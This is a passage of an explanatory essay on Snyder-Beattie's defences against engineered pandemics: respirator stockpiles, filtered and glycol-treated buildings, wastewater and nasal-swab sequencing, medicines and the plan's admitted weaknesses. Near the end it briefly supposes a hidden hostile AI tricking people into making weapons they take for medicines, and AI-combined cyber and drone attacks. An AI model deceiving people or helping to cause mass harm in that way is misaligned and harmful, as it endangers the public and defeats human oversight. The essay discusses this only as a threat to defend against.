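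He said this mask would fit about 90% of faces on the first try without training. If so, 3 million of 30 million workers would need help or a different mask. Beards are another problem because they break the seal.

Comfort matters because workers might have to wear the masks for months. Healthcare workers dislike elastomeric respirators, which look frightening, muffle speech and collect moisture inside. Snyder-Beattie had not yet worn one for a full working week, though his team planned to try it.

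People's behaviour during COVID-19 is a reason to doubt that they would wear masks properly. Snyder-Beattie replied that COVID-19 killed many people but was perhaps not deadly enough to make everyone take drastic precautions, and that people would be far more careful if infection meant certain death. That is plausible, and fear might persuade people to shave so that their masks seal. But frightened people could still fail to notice a leak, and they would still have to take their masks off to eat.

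Delivering the respirators within 24 hours may be harder than buying them. One commenter on the essay doubted that the Federal Emergency Management Agency could do this during a global emergency, and asked whether the $500 million included distribution. Another suggested the military's Defense Logistics Agency, which already has a national network, but did not answer the question about cost. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, a 2026 post about a training programme, says that getting respirators to a country's critical workers takes months. Storing respirators at power plants and waterworks in advance would avoid much of that delay.

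### Clean buildings

In a pandemic that spreads only between people, isolation would make most homes safe enough, and Snyder-Beattie said masks would temporarily be almost the only equipment needed. Biohardening is essential in his plan when a pathogen survives outdoors and can blow in through windows and cracks. The research organisation RAND also considers a scenario in which a pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment, and recommends more research into possible defences.

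Keeping people safe in such conditions is possible on a small scale. David Vetter, a boy with severe immune deficiencies, lived for 12 years in a sterile room and a plastic enclosure. Laboratories raise mice without immune systems using little more than plastic sheeting, air filters and careful procedures. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for all their citizens, built to withstand biological and chemical attack, but these would protect only about 0.2% of the world's population.

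Even at the low estimate in *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000*, building a new shelter for each of America's roughly 130 million households would cost $1.3 trillion. The post also warns that nobody knows what concentration of mirror bacteria a shelter would have to keep out, so designers must aim for very high protection. Snyder-Beattie therefore looks for ways to convert existing buildings with materials that people already have.

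#### Filtered air and ultraviolet light

He thinks filtering the air is probably the best option. A fan blows outside air into the building through a high-grade filter. This raises the indoor pressure slightly, so air leaks out through the cracks and the air coming in has to pass through the filter. He estimates that about 60% of American houses have furnace fans powerful enough to do this.

There are not enough high-grade filters for all those houses, but he suggests that people could make them from the fibreglass in their home insulation. The Manhattan Project made the first such filters from similar fibres to stop radioactive dust. The fans would need constant electricity, and people would have to work outside to maintain supplies of power, food and water, so he says biohardening is not much use in this scenario without masks.

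Ultraviolet light can kill pathogens in the air and on surfaces. One form, far-UVC, could be installed without altering existing buildings much. Snyder-Beattie wants more studies and wider use, but he doesn't think anyone could install enough lamps everywhere within two years.

#### Glycol vapour

Propylene glycol and triethylene glycol form an invisible vapour that kills pathogens, apparently by drying them out and damaging their membranes. Theatre fog machines use glycols, and the gas industry uses triethylene glycol in large quantities. Snyder-Beattie cited studies from the 1940s, including some in military barracks, that found roughly a 10,000-fold reduction in airborne pathogens. He later added that this was close to a best case, and he expects only about a 30-fold reduction with normal ventilation.

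A calculation shows why the difference is so large. Suppose pathogens survive in the vapour for two minutes on average. In a sealed room, only 1 in 10,000 would remain after about 18 minutes. But if contaminated outdoor air replaces the room's air once an hour, new pathogens keep arriving, and the indoor level settles at about 1/31 of the outdoor level. Ventilation also carries the vapour away, so people have to keep adding more.

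Whether the United States has enough glycol for its buildings depends on the dose and ventilation rate. Snyder-Beattie estimated that the country makes about 80,000 tonnes of triethylene glycol a year, inferring this from world production and the American share of a related chemical. At the highest dose and ventilation rate he considered, that would cover about 3 billion cubic metres, roughly the volume of all the country's industrial buildings. At the lowest, it would cover every building in the country twice. He called glycols extremely safe to breathe but wanted more research on long-term exposure.

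He suggested ordinary disinfectants, including ethanol, for surfaces, but his supply figure looks wrong. He writes that the United States makes 550 million tonnes of ethanol a year, enough to clean every home's floors almost four times a day. It actually makes about 16 billion gallons, or roughly 50 million tonnes, enough to clean them about once every three days.

#### The target and the missing tests

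Snyder-Beattie wanted a guidebook or an AI assistant, ready by the end of 2027, that would let a randomly chosen group of people convert a building within two weeks. The converted building should cut exposure to pathogens in the environment by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. He estimated that this work would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Glycol vapour alone would not be enough, because it gives a 30-fold reduction and filters would have to provide another 33-fold to reach even the lowest target.

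Most of this was still only a plan in 2025. One researcher had spent a small part of their time working out which household materials might be suitable, and nobody was working full-time on improvised filters or glycol supplies. Wiblin asked whether a house under positive pressure would be as foolproof as it sounded, and Snyder-Beattie said someone needed to test it.

His team has since started a blog. Its announcement, *Introducing Defenses in Depth*, lists a post arguing that it may be possible to improvise a high-grade shelter. But in 2026 the team still had basic measurements on its research agenda. On the MATS page *Aman Patel, Adin Richards*, two of his staff offer to supervise trainee researchers. They propose collecting data on how well improvised filters work and how much air household fans can push, and looking for flaws in the instructions for making clean rooms at home. It is unclear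 whether anyone has yet tested a complete converted home against the 1,000-fold target.

### Progress by December 2026

When Snyder-Beattie described the respirator project in August 2025, the new nonprofit behind it had an interim chief executive and about three full-time staff. It had not decided whether to raise money from donors, persuade governments to buy masks, or do both. It's unclear how many masks it has produced or stored since then.

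The figures for government purchases are firmer. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Homeland Security bought about 2.7 million elastomeric respirators in 2023 and 2024, which is 9% of Snyder-Beattie's American target. The Department of Defense had also placed an order, but he didn't give its size.

Staffing remains a constraint. In *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*, Bakerlee counts about 160 people worldwide working full-time on biological threats to human survival, and the fellowship post says possibly fewer than 30 of them work on defences of this kind. In October 2026, Scharfman and Strahle wrote that there were measures to reduce the risk but no teams to research and deploy them. A commenter on *AIxBio looks pretty bad* blamed much of the delay on a lack of industrial production capacity and the difficulty of distributing equipment.

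If the 2.7 million federal masks are all still usable and nobody has added to them, reaching 30 million by the end of 2027 would take about 2.1 million new masks a month. At $10 each, that is $21 million a month, which a large donor or a government could afford. The building guide would cost far less, but nobody can write reliable instructions until researchers have tested the filters, fans and finished rooms.

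## Detection, medicines and the limits of the plan

Masks and clean buildings help only if people know there is a threat. Detection, the third of Snyder-Beattie's four pillars, is meant to catch a disease that spreads widely before it makes anyone seriously ill. The fourth, medical countermeasures, has to end the emergency while the other pillars keep people alive. He thinks technology will eventually favour the defender in both, but neither is as close to working as a stockpile of masks.

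### Diseases that spread without symptoms

Hospitals find a new disease when sick people turn up. Snyder-Beattie described the usual steps to 80,000 Hours. A doctor who can't explain a group of patients' symptoms runs standard tests. If those come back negative, the doctor will probably send a sample to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, which sequences all the genetic material in it. This can be fast. Scientists sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two weeks of the first cluster of cases in Wuhan. But in Seattle, where the virus arrived at the height of the flu season, doctors sent patients home untested because their symptoms looked like flu.

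An infection with no early symptoms could spread much further. HIV usually takes eight to ten years to cause severe illness, and it spread for decades before anyone discovered it in the 1980s. Snyder-Beattie's worst case is a similar infection that spreads through the air. Most of the world could catch it before doctors had a reason to investigate.

He therefore wants to skip to the last step and sequence samples from people who seem healthy. In April 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) announced a $3 million grant from Open Philanthropy to expand its wastewater sequencing. Staff take a sample from a sewage treatment plant, remove much of the bacteria, extract the remaining DNA and RNA, and sequence them as a huge number of short fragments, called reads. Software flags reads that match known viruses or show signs of genetic engineering, and analysts check them. The NAO has also worked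 on detecting sequences that become steadily more common, as any spreading pathogen's sequences must.

One sample can cover a whole city, but very little of it comes from respiratory viruses. The NAO's researchers estimate that if 1% of residents caught COVID-19 in the past week, about one read in 10 million would come from the virus. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* gives a typical depth of about 1 billion read pairs per sample, so roughly 100 of them would come from the virus. For influenza the number would be between 1 and 10.

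Nasal swabs contain far more of the virus. In a pool of swabs from 200 people, with the same share infected, about one read in 5,000 would come from the COVID-19 virus, 2,000 times the share in wastewater. But somebody has to stand in a busy public place and ask strangers for samples, at a rate of about 30 an hour. SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning* describes pilot data suggesting that, for the same money, swabs could detect respiratory pathogens earlier than wastewater.

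Both methods currently work better for viruses than for bacteria, so they fall short of the complete generality Snyder-Beattie wants. He acknowledged this and said the team was looking for ways to widen the range. He doesn't think mirror bacteria would need a detection system, because dying forests and animals would make the disaster obvious. But those signs would appear late, and he argues for detection on the grounds that even a day's extra warning matters.

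### How much warning sequencing could give

In his October 2025 essay, Snyder-Beattie set a target of recognising any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world's population has caught it. He assumed that infections double every three days. If 0.1% of people have caught the disease, the share reaches 51% after nine doublings (0.1% × 2^9), or 27 days. If 1% have caught it, the share passes 50% after fewer than six doublings, or about 17 days.

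Simple doubling slightly understates how long an outbreak takes to spread, because growth slows as the pathogen runs out of new people to infect. In a basic model with this slowdown, an outbreak takes 30 days to grow from 0.1% to 50%, and 20 days to grow from 1% to 50%. Delays in the laboratory matter more. The NAO renamed itself SecureBio Detection in early 2026, and later that year SecureBio reported taking 14 days to turn a sample into a usable result. With simple doubling at Snyder-Beattie's assumed rate, infections would double nearly five times in those 14 days, taking an outbreak from 1% at sampling to about 25% when the result arrived.

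The table shows how many days would remain before half the population had caught the disease, assuming simple doubling every three days.

| Share infected at sampling | Immediate result | Result in 3 days | Result in 7 days | Result in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27 | 24 | 20 | 13 |
| 1% | 17 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| 2% | 14 | 11 | 7 | 0 |

Detecting a disease when 0.1% of people are infected costs about ten times as much as detecting it at 1%, because a tenth as many people shed a tenth as much genetic material. A wastewater sample that would have yielded 1 to 10 influenza reads would yield one at most, so the laboratory would have to sequence ten times as much to see the same signal. Wiblin raised this in the interview, and Snyder-Beattie agreed that it was a big problem.

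On these assumptions, spending ten times as much on sequencing gives 10 more days of warning, while cutting the turnaround from 14 days to 3 gives 11, so speed looks like the better investment for now. The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million to reach a three-day turnaround within a year, mostly through better transport, automation and data handling. The grant also pays for swab programmes in three more cities. SecureBio says a system that could robustly protect a country would need significantly more money. In his essay, Snyder-Beattie put the cost of a robust early version at less than about $100 million a year.

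It is unclear how close the system has come to 0.1%. In August 2025 Snyder-Beattie expected the NAO to be able to detect a pathogen at about 1% by the end of that year, which he called "not very good". That April, the NAO had estimated about 2% for a virus that sheds like influenza, with three of the largest available sequencing runs every week. Detection also depends heavily on luck. In one NAO simulation with a single large run a week, an influenza-like virus had typically infected 2.5% of the monitored population when the alarm was raised, but at least 14% in the unluckiest tenth of cases.

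Newer results are encouraging but don't include an updated percentage. In its March update, SecureBio (2026) reported that its network had detected a single measles case among more than a million people served by one sewer system. That is far below 0.1%, but nobody knows how many other measles cases the network missed. Its fastest measles warning reached a local health partner seven days after sampling. The team had also collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs.

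These percentages are for people in monitored areas, whereas Snyder-Beattie's target is for the whole world. When he gave the interview, the network covered just over 20 American wastewater systems. A disease that began elsewhere could be common abroad before it appeared in any of them. Aircraft waste could help because it comes from travellers, and the cold and detergent preserve it. SecureBio found that human viruses made up a much larger share of the reads from aircraft waste than from city sewage.

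Snyder-Beattie doesn't expect sequencing to contain an outbreak, and thinks traditional surveillance is more likely to do that. He values an early alarm because governments can't begin an emergency effort until they know about the emergency. He said that by the end of the Second World War, the United States was spending about 41% of its economic output on the war, and Japan 76%. He estimated that if the United States spent half of its $30 trillion economy on fighting a pandemic, each day gained would bring forward $100 billion of work, a figure he later corrected to about $50 billion. Spending $15 trillion over a year comes to $41 billion a day. No government could redirect that much on the first day, so this is an upper limit on what a day's warning might be worth.

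### Whether checking is easier than creating

AI could undermine detection by helping an attacker disguise a pathogen. Snyder-Beattie said that better tools for designing proteins might let someone build a virus that works like a known one but has an unfamiliar genetic sequence. DNA synthesis screening and the software that searches wastewater might then miss it.

He nevertheless expects detection to favour the defender in the long run, if someone puts enough resources into it. He argues that an AI able to disguise a pathogen should also be able to recognise a disguised one, because checking something is generally easier than creating it. He compared this to P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every problem whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check.

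The comparison is weaker for pathogens than for puzzles. Sudoku has fixed rules, so a checker can tell whether an answer is correct, but nobody has a complete set of rules for which genetic sequences are dangerous. The defender also sees only scattered fragments of a design among billions of harmless fragments, and has to catch every dangerous design because the attacker needs only one to go undetected.

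False alarms are another problem. SecureBio plans to sequence 80 billion read pairs a week, so if software wrongly flagged one pair in a million, analysts would face 80,000 false alarms every week. SecureBio now gives flagged reads to leading AI models, which handle the clear-cut cases, and this has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%.

Even perfect detection software would need someone to collect sewage or swabs in each city, take them to a laboratory, pay for the sequencing and repeat the work every week. An attacker with a contagious pathogen needs no operation on that scale, and Snyder-Beattie sees the same imbalance with masks. His argument about checking gives some reason to expect good detection software, but it will protect only the places that pay for sampling.

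### Why medicines come last

Snyder-Beattie expects medicines to end a biological catastrophe, much as vaccines let countries come out of the COVID-19 lockdowns, but he doesn't expect them to arrive in time to prevent one. The first COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year. The 100 Days Mission, an international effort, aims to cut that to 100 days, but by his figures the Omicron variant infected about 80% of China's population in six weeks.

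By the arithmetic he used for detection, an infection that doubles every three days can double 33 times in 100 days, enough to go from one person to more than 8 billion. If the alarm came when 0.1% of people were infected, half the population would have caught the disease more than ten weeks before a 100-day vaccine was ready, and factories would then have to make billions of doses. Masks and clean buildings have to slow the spread for all of that time.

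Developing the medicines in advance would close the gap, but Snyder-Beattie doubts that anyone can guess which ones an attacker won't be able to evade. He mentioned Australian researchers who were trying to sterilise mice and accidentally produced a virus that killed even vaccinated ones. He also described the human immune system as a fixed target, and said people might find fundamental weaknesses in it as technology improves.

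Knowing the pathogen may not be enough either. Researchers have spent 40 years trying to make a vaccine for HIV, which infects the immune cells that a vaccine relies on. Bacteria are generally harder to vaccinate against than viruses, and Snyder-Beattie doesn't think the mRNA technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines would suit mirror bacteria. Antibiotics might work, but people would have to take them every day for the rest of their lives. He estimated that all of America's antibiotic production, including what goes to farms, would cover only about 10% of Americans.

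#### The wrench hypothesis

His long-term optimism about medicines comes from what he calls the wrench hypothesis, named after throwing a wrench into a machine's gears. Anything that copies itself has to take in molecules from its surroundings and process them with delicate working parts. A molecule of the right shape can stick to one of those parts and jam it, which is how antibiotics work. The pathogen can't easily keep such molecules out, because a defender could attach the harmful piece to a nutrient the pathogen needs. Viruses rely mostly on the machinery of the cells they infect, but every virus makes at least one or two parts of its own, and most antiviral drugs target those.

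The defender also moves second, and can look for the weakest part of the attacker's chosen design, or for ten weak parts at once. Wiblin objected that the same technology could find endless new poisons for the human body. Snyder-Beattie answered that poisons don't copy themselves, so an attacker would still have to deliver them to everyone.

The hypothesis is plausible as a claim about what is physically possible. It is harder to find a molecule that jams the pathogen without harming the patient, and a virus with one or two parts of its own offers few targets. The hypothesis also puts no limit on how long the search will take. Researchers found drugs that jam HIV's machinery, but highly effective combinations became available only about 15 years after doctors first recognised AIDS.

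Snyder-Beattie hopes that AI can eventually make this search very fast. A laboratory would enter a pathogen's genetic sequence into a far more powerful successor to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The AI would work out what each part does and design a large library of molecules to block those parts. Researchers would then discard any molecules that might be toxic or slow to manufacture, and make and test the rest.

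He called this "kind of a sci-fi technology" with many bottlenecks, and did not think anyone could build it within his two-and-a-half-year programme. One researcher on his team was studying those bottlenecks. He said few people work on new antivirals and antibiotics. Wiblin could not think of a case in which anyone had produced an effective one against a newly discovered disease within a year.

One part of the process, designing proteins that bind to a target, has improved quickly. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, wrote in October 2026 that about one in a thousand of these designs worked in 2022, and that by 2025 about half did. Laboratories therefore have to try far fewer designs. The improvement does much less to shorten safety tests in people or factory construction, the kind of physical work that Snyder-Beattie expects AI to speed up least.

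### Plans that give medicines more weight

Some proposals from 2026 give medicines a higher priority. Kaelber argues that defence should rest mainly on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. He thinks AI tools can change the properties of existing viruses but can't invent entirely new ones, and that they are on track to produce cures before harms.

This is close to the list-based approach that Snyder-Beattie rejects. They disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind. Kaelber is writing about the near term and distrusts scenarios in which a "supervirus" destroys civilisation, while Snyder-Beattie is planning for the worst case. But Kaelber also writes that AI already lets moderately skilled people alter viruses to evade existing drugs. If so, someone could alter even a known virus to resist the drugs stockpiled for it, and masks would still be useful while researchers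 developed a new drug.

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* also has five pillars. The first three are access to AI for trusted defenders, faster medical countermeasures and earlier warning systems. The other two are diagnostics and response, and measuring risk and resilience. None of the headings mentions masks or buildings. The order may not be a ranking, and an AI company can help drug designers more than it can help mask factories, so the plan could complement Snyder-Beattie's. It would be a poor substitute for his if the medicines took months to arrive.

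Deterrence has a supporting role in Snyder-Beattie's plan. Working defences make an attack less attractive, which he called "deterrence by denial". Threats of retaliation would probably be less effective against terrorist groups, because some may not care about surviving.

### Why he ranks threats to crops lower

When Snyder-Beattie joined Open Philanthropy, he worried that it might spend everything on protecting people and then find that the real danger was to agriculture. Listing ways to attack crops could have given attackers ideas, so his team instead had a researcher assume the worst outcome, in which all crops die at once, at the worst point in the harvest cycle, and nobody can ever grow them again.

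The researcher concluded that the United States could still feed its whole population for 500 years. The country has about 18 months of food in its supply chain, much of it intended for animals. In that time it could build factories that feed natural gas to edible bacteria, a process companies already use to make fish food. The factories would use about 15% of the country's gas production and 6% of its electricity, and building them would cost about $500 billion, by Snyder-Beattie's corrected figure. Farmers facing a less extreme attack could switch crops or plant resistant varieties.

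He ranks damage to the wider environment lower still, because it would take so long. Even if all photosynthesis stopped, he said, the atmosphere would hold enough oxygen for 1,000 years.

The food calculation shows that one unusually well-supplied country could in principle avoid starvation. Many European countries have closer to six months of food, and poorer countries often have less gas. The $500 billion is more than 500 times what he proposed to spend on the first three pillars. If mirror bacteria killed crops and threatened people at the same time, workers would have to wear respirators while building the factories.

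### The weaknesses he admits

When asked what would make the plan fail, Snyder-Beattie began with human error. Much of the plan exists only on paper, and he wanted people to test, for example, how well masks still fit after eight or ten hours.

He also said the plan could not withstand a simultaneous nuclear war. The same enemy could cause both a pandemic and a nuclear war, and Soviet planners intended to follow nuclear strikes with biological weapons. Disaster planners usually treat disasters as independent, which could understate the chance of both happening together. If the two were independent and each had a 1% chance of starting in a given year, both would start in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average. Stockpiled masks would still help, including against fallout, but homes without electricity could not run the fans that keep their air clean.

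A hostile AI might combine weapons in a similar way. Snyder-Beattie mentioned cyberattacks and drones that hunt people down. Responding to such an attack would require more people to work outside their homes, including some to repair computer networks or shut down data centres. His target of 30 million respirators for the United States covers essential workers in a purely biological emergency, so it would probably be too low for a combined attack.

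Masks for American workers alone can't secure the supply of medicines. Some COVID-19 vaccines had supply chains with more than 200 components from many countries. A country that protected only its own essential workers might keep its electricity running but still lack supplies for its vaccine factories. Snyder-Beattie accepted this and said he wanted the plan to spread well beyond the United States.

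Stronger defences could also make AI companies less careful, if executives or regulators see early warning and masks as a replacement for model safeguards. The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio makes this a practical concern, because SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. SecureBio says a separate team does the testing and the grant places no limits on what it can publish. For now the defences are too incomplete to justify weaker safeguards, and Snyder-Beattie still puts prevention first.

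The plan depends most on the assumption that someone can stop the attacks once they begin. This came up only when Wiblin asked about an attacker who releases a new disease every month. Snyder-Beattie expected more powerful countries to crush a state that used biological weapons, and the whole world to hunt for a terrorist. He thought the assumption was reasonably safe, except perhaps against a hidden AI, which might trick people into making new weapons they believed were medicines.

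Human attackers could also undermine the assumption. He noted that the US State Department believes Russia and North Korea have active biological weapons programmes, and both countries have nuclear weapons, so other countries could not easily defeat either one. A slow-acting infection, the kind his detection system is designed to catch, would also give an attacker months or years to disappear or release something else before anyone started looking. Each new pathogen would restart the 100-day wait for a vaccine, but the same masks and filters would keep working as long as people could keep using them.
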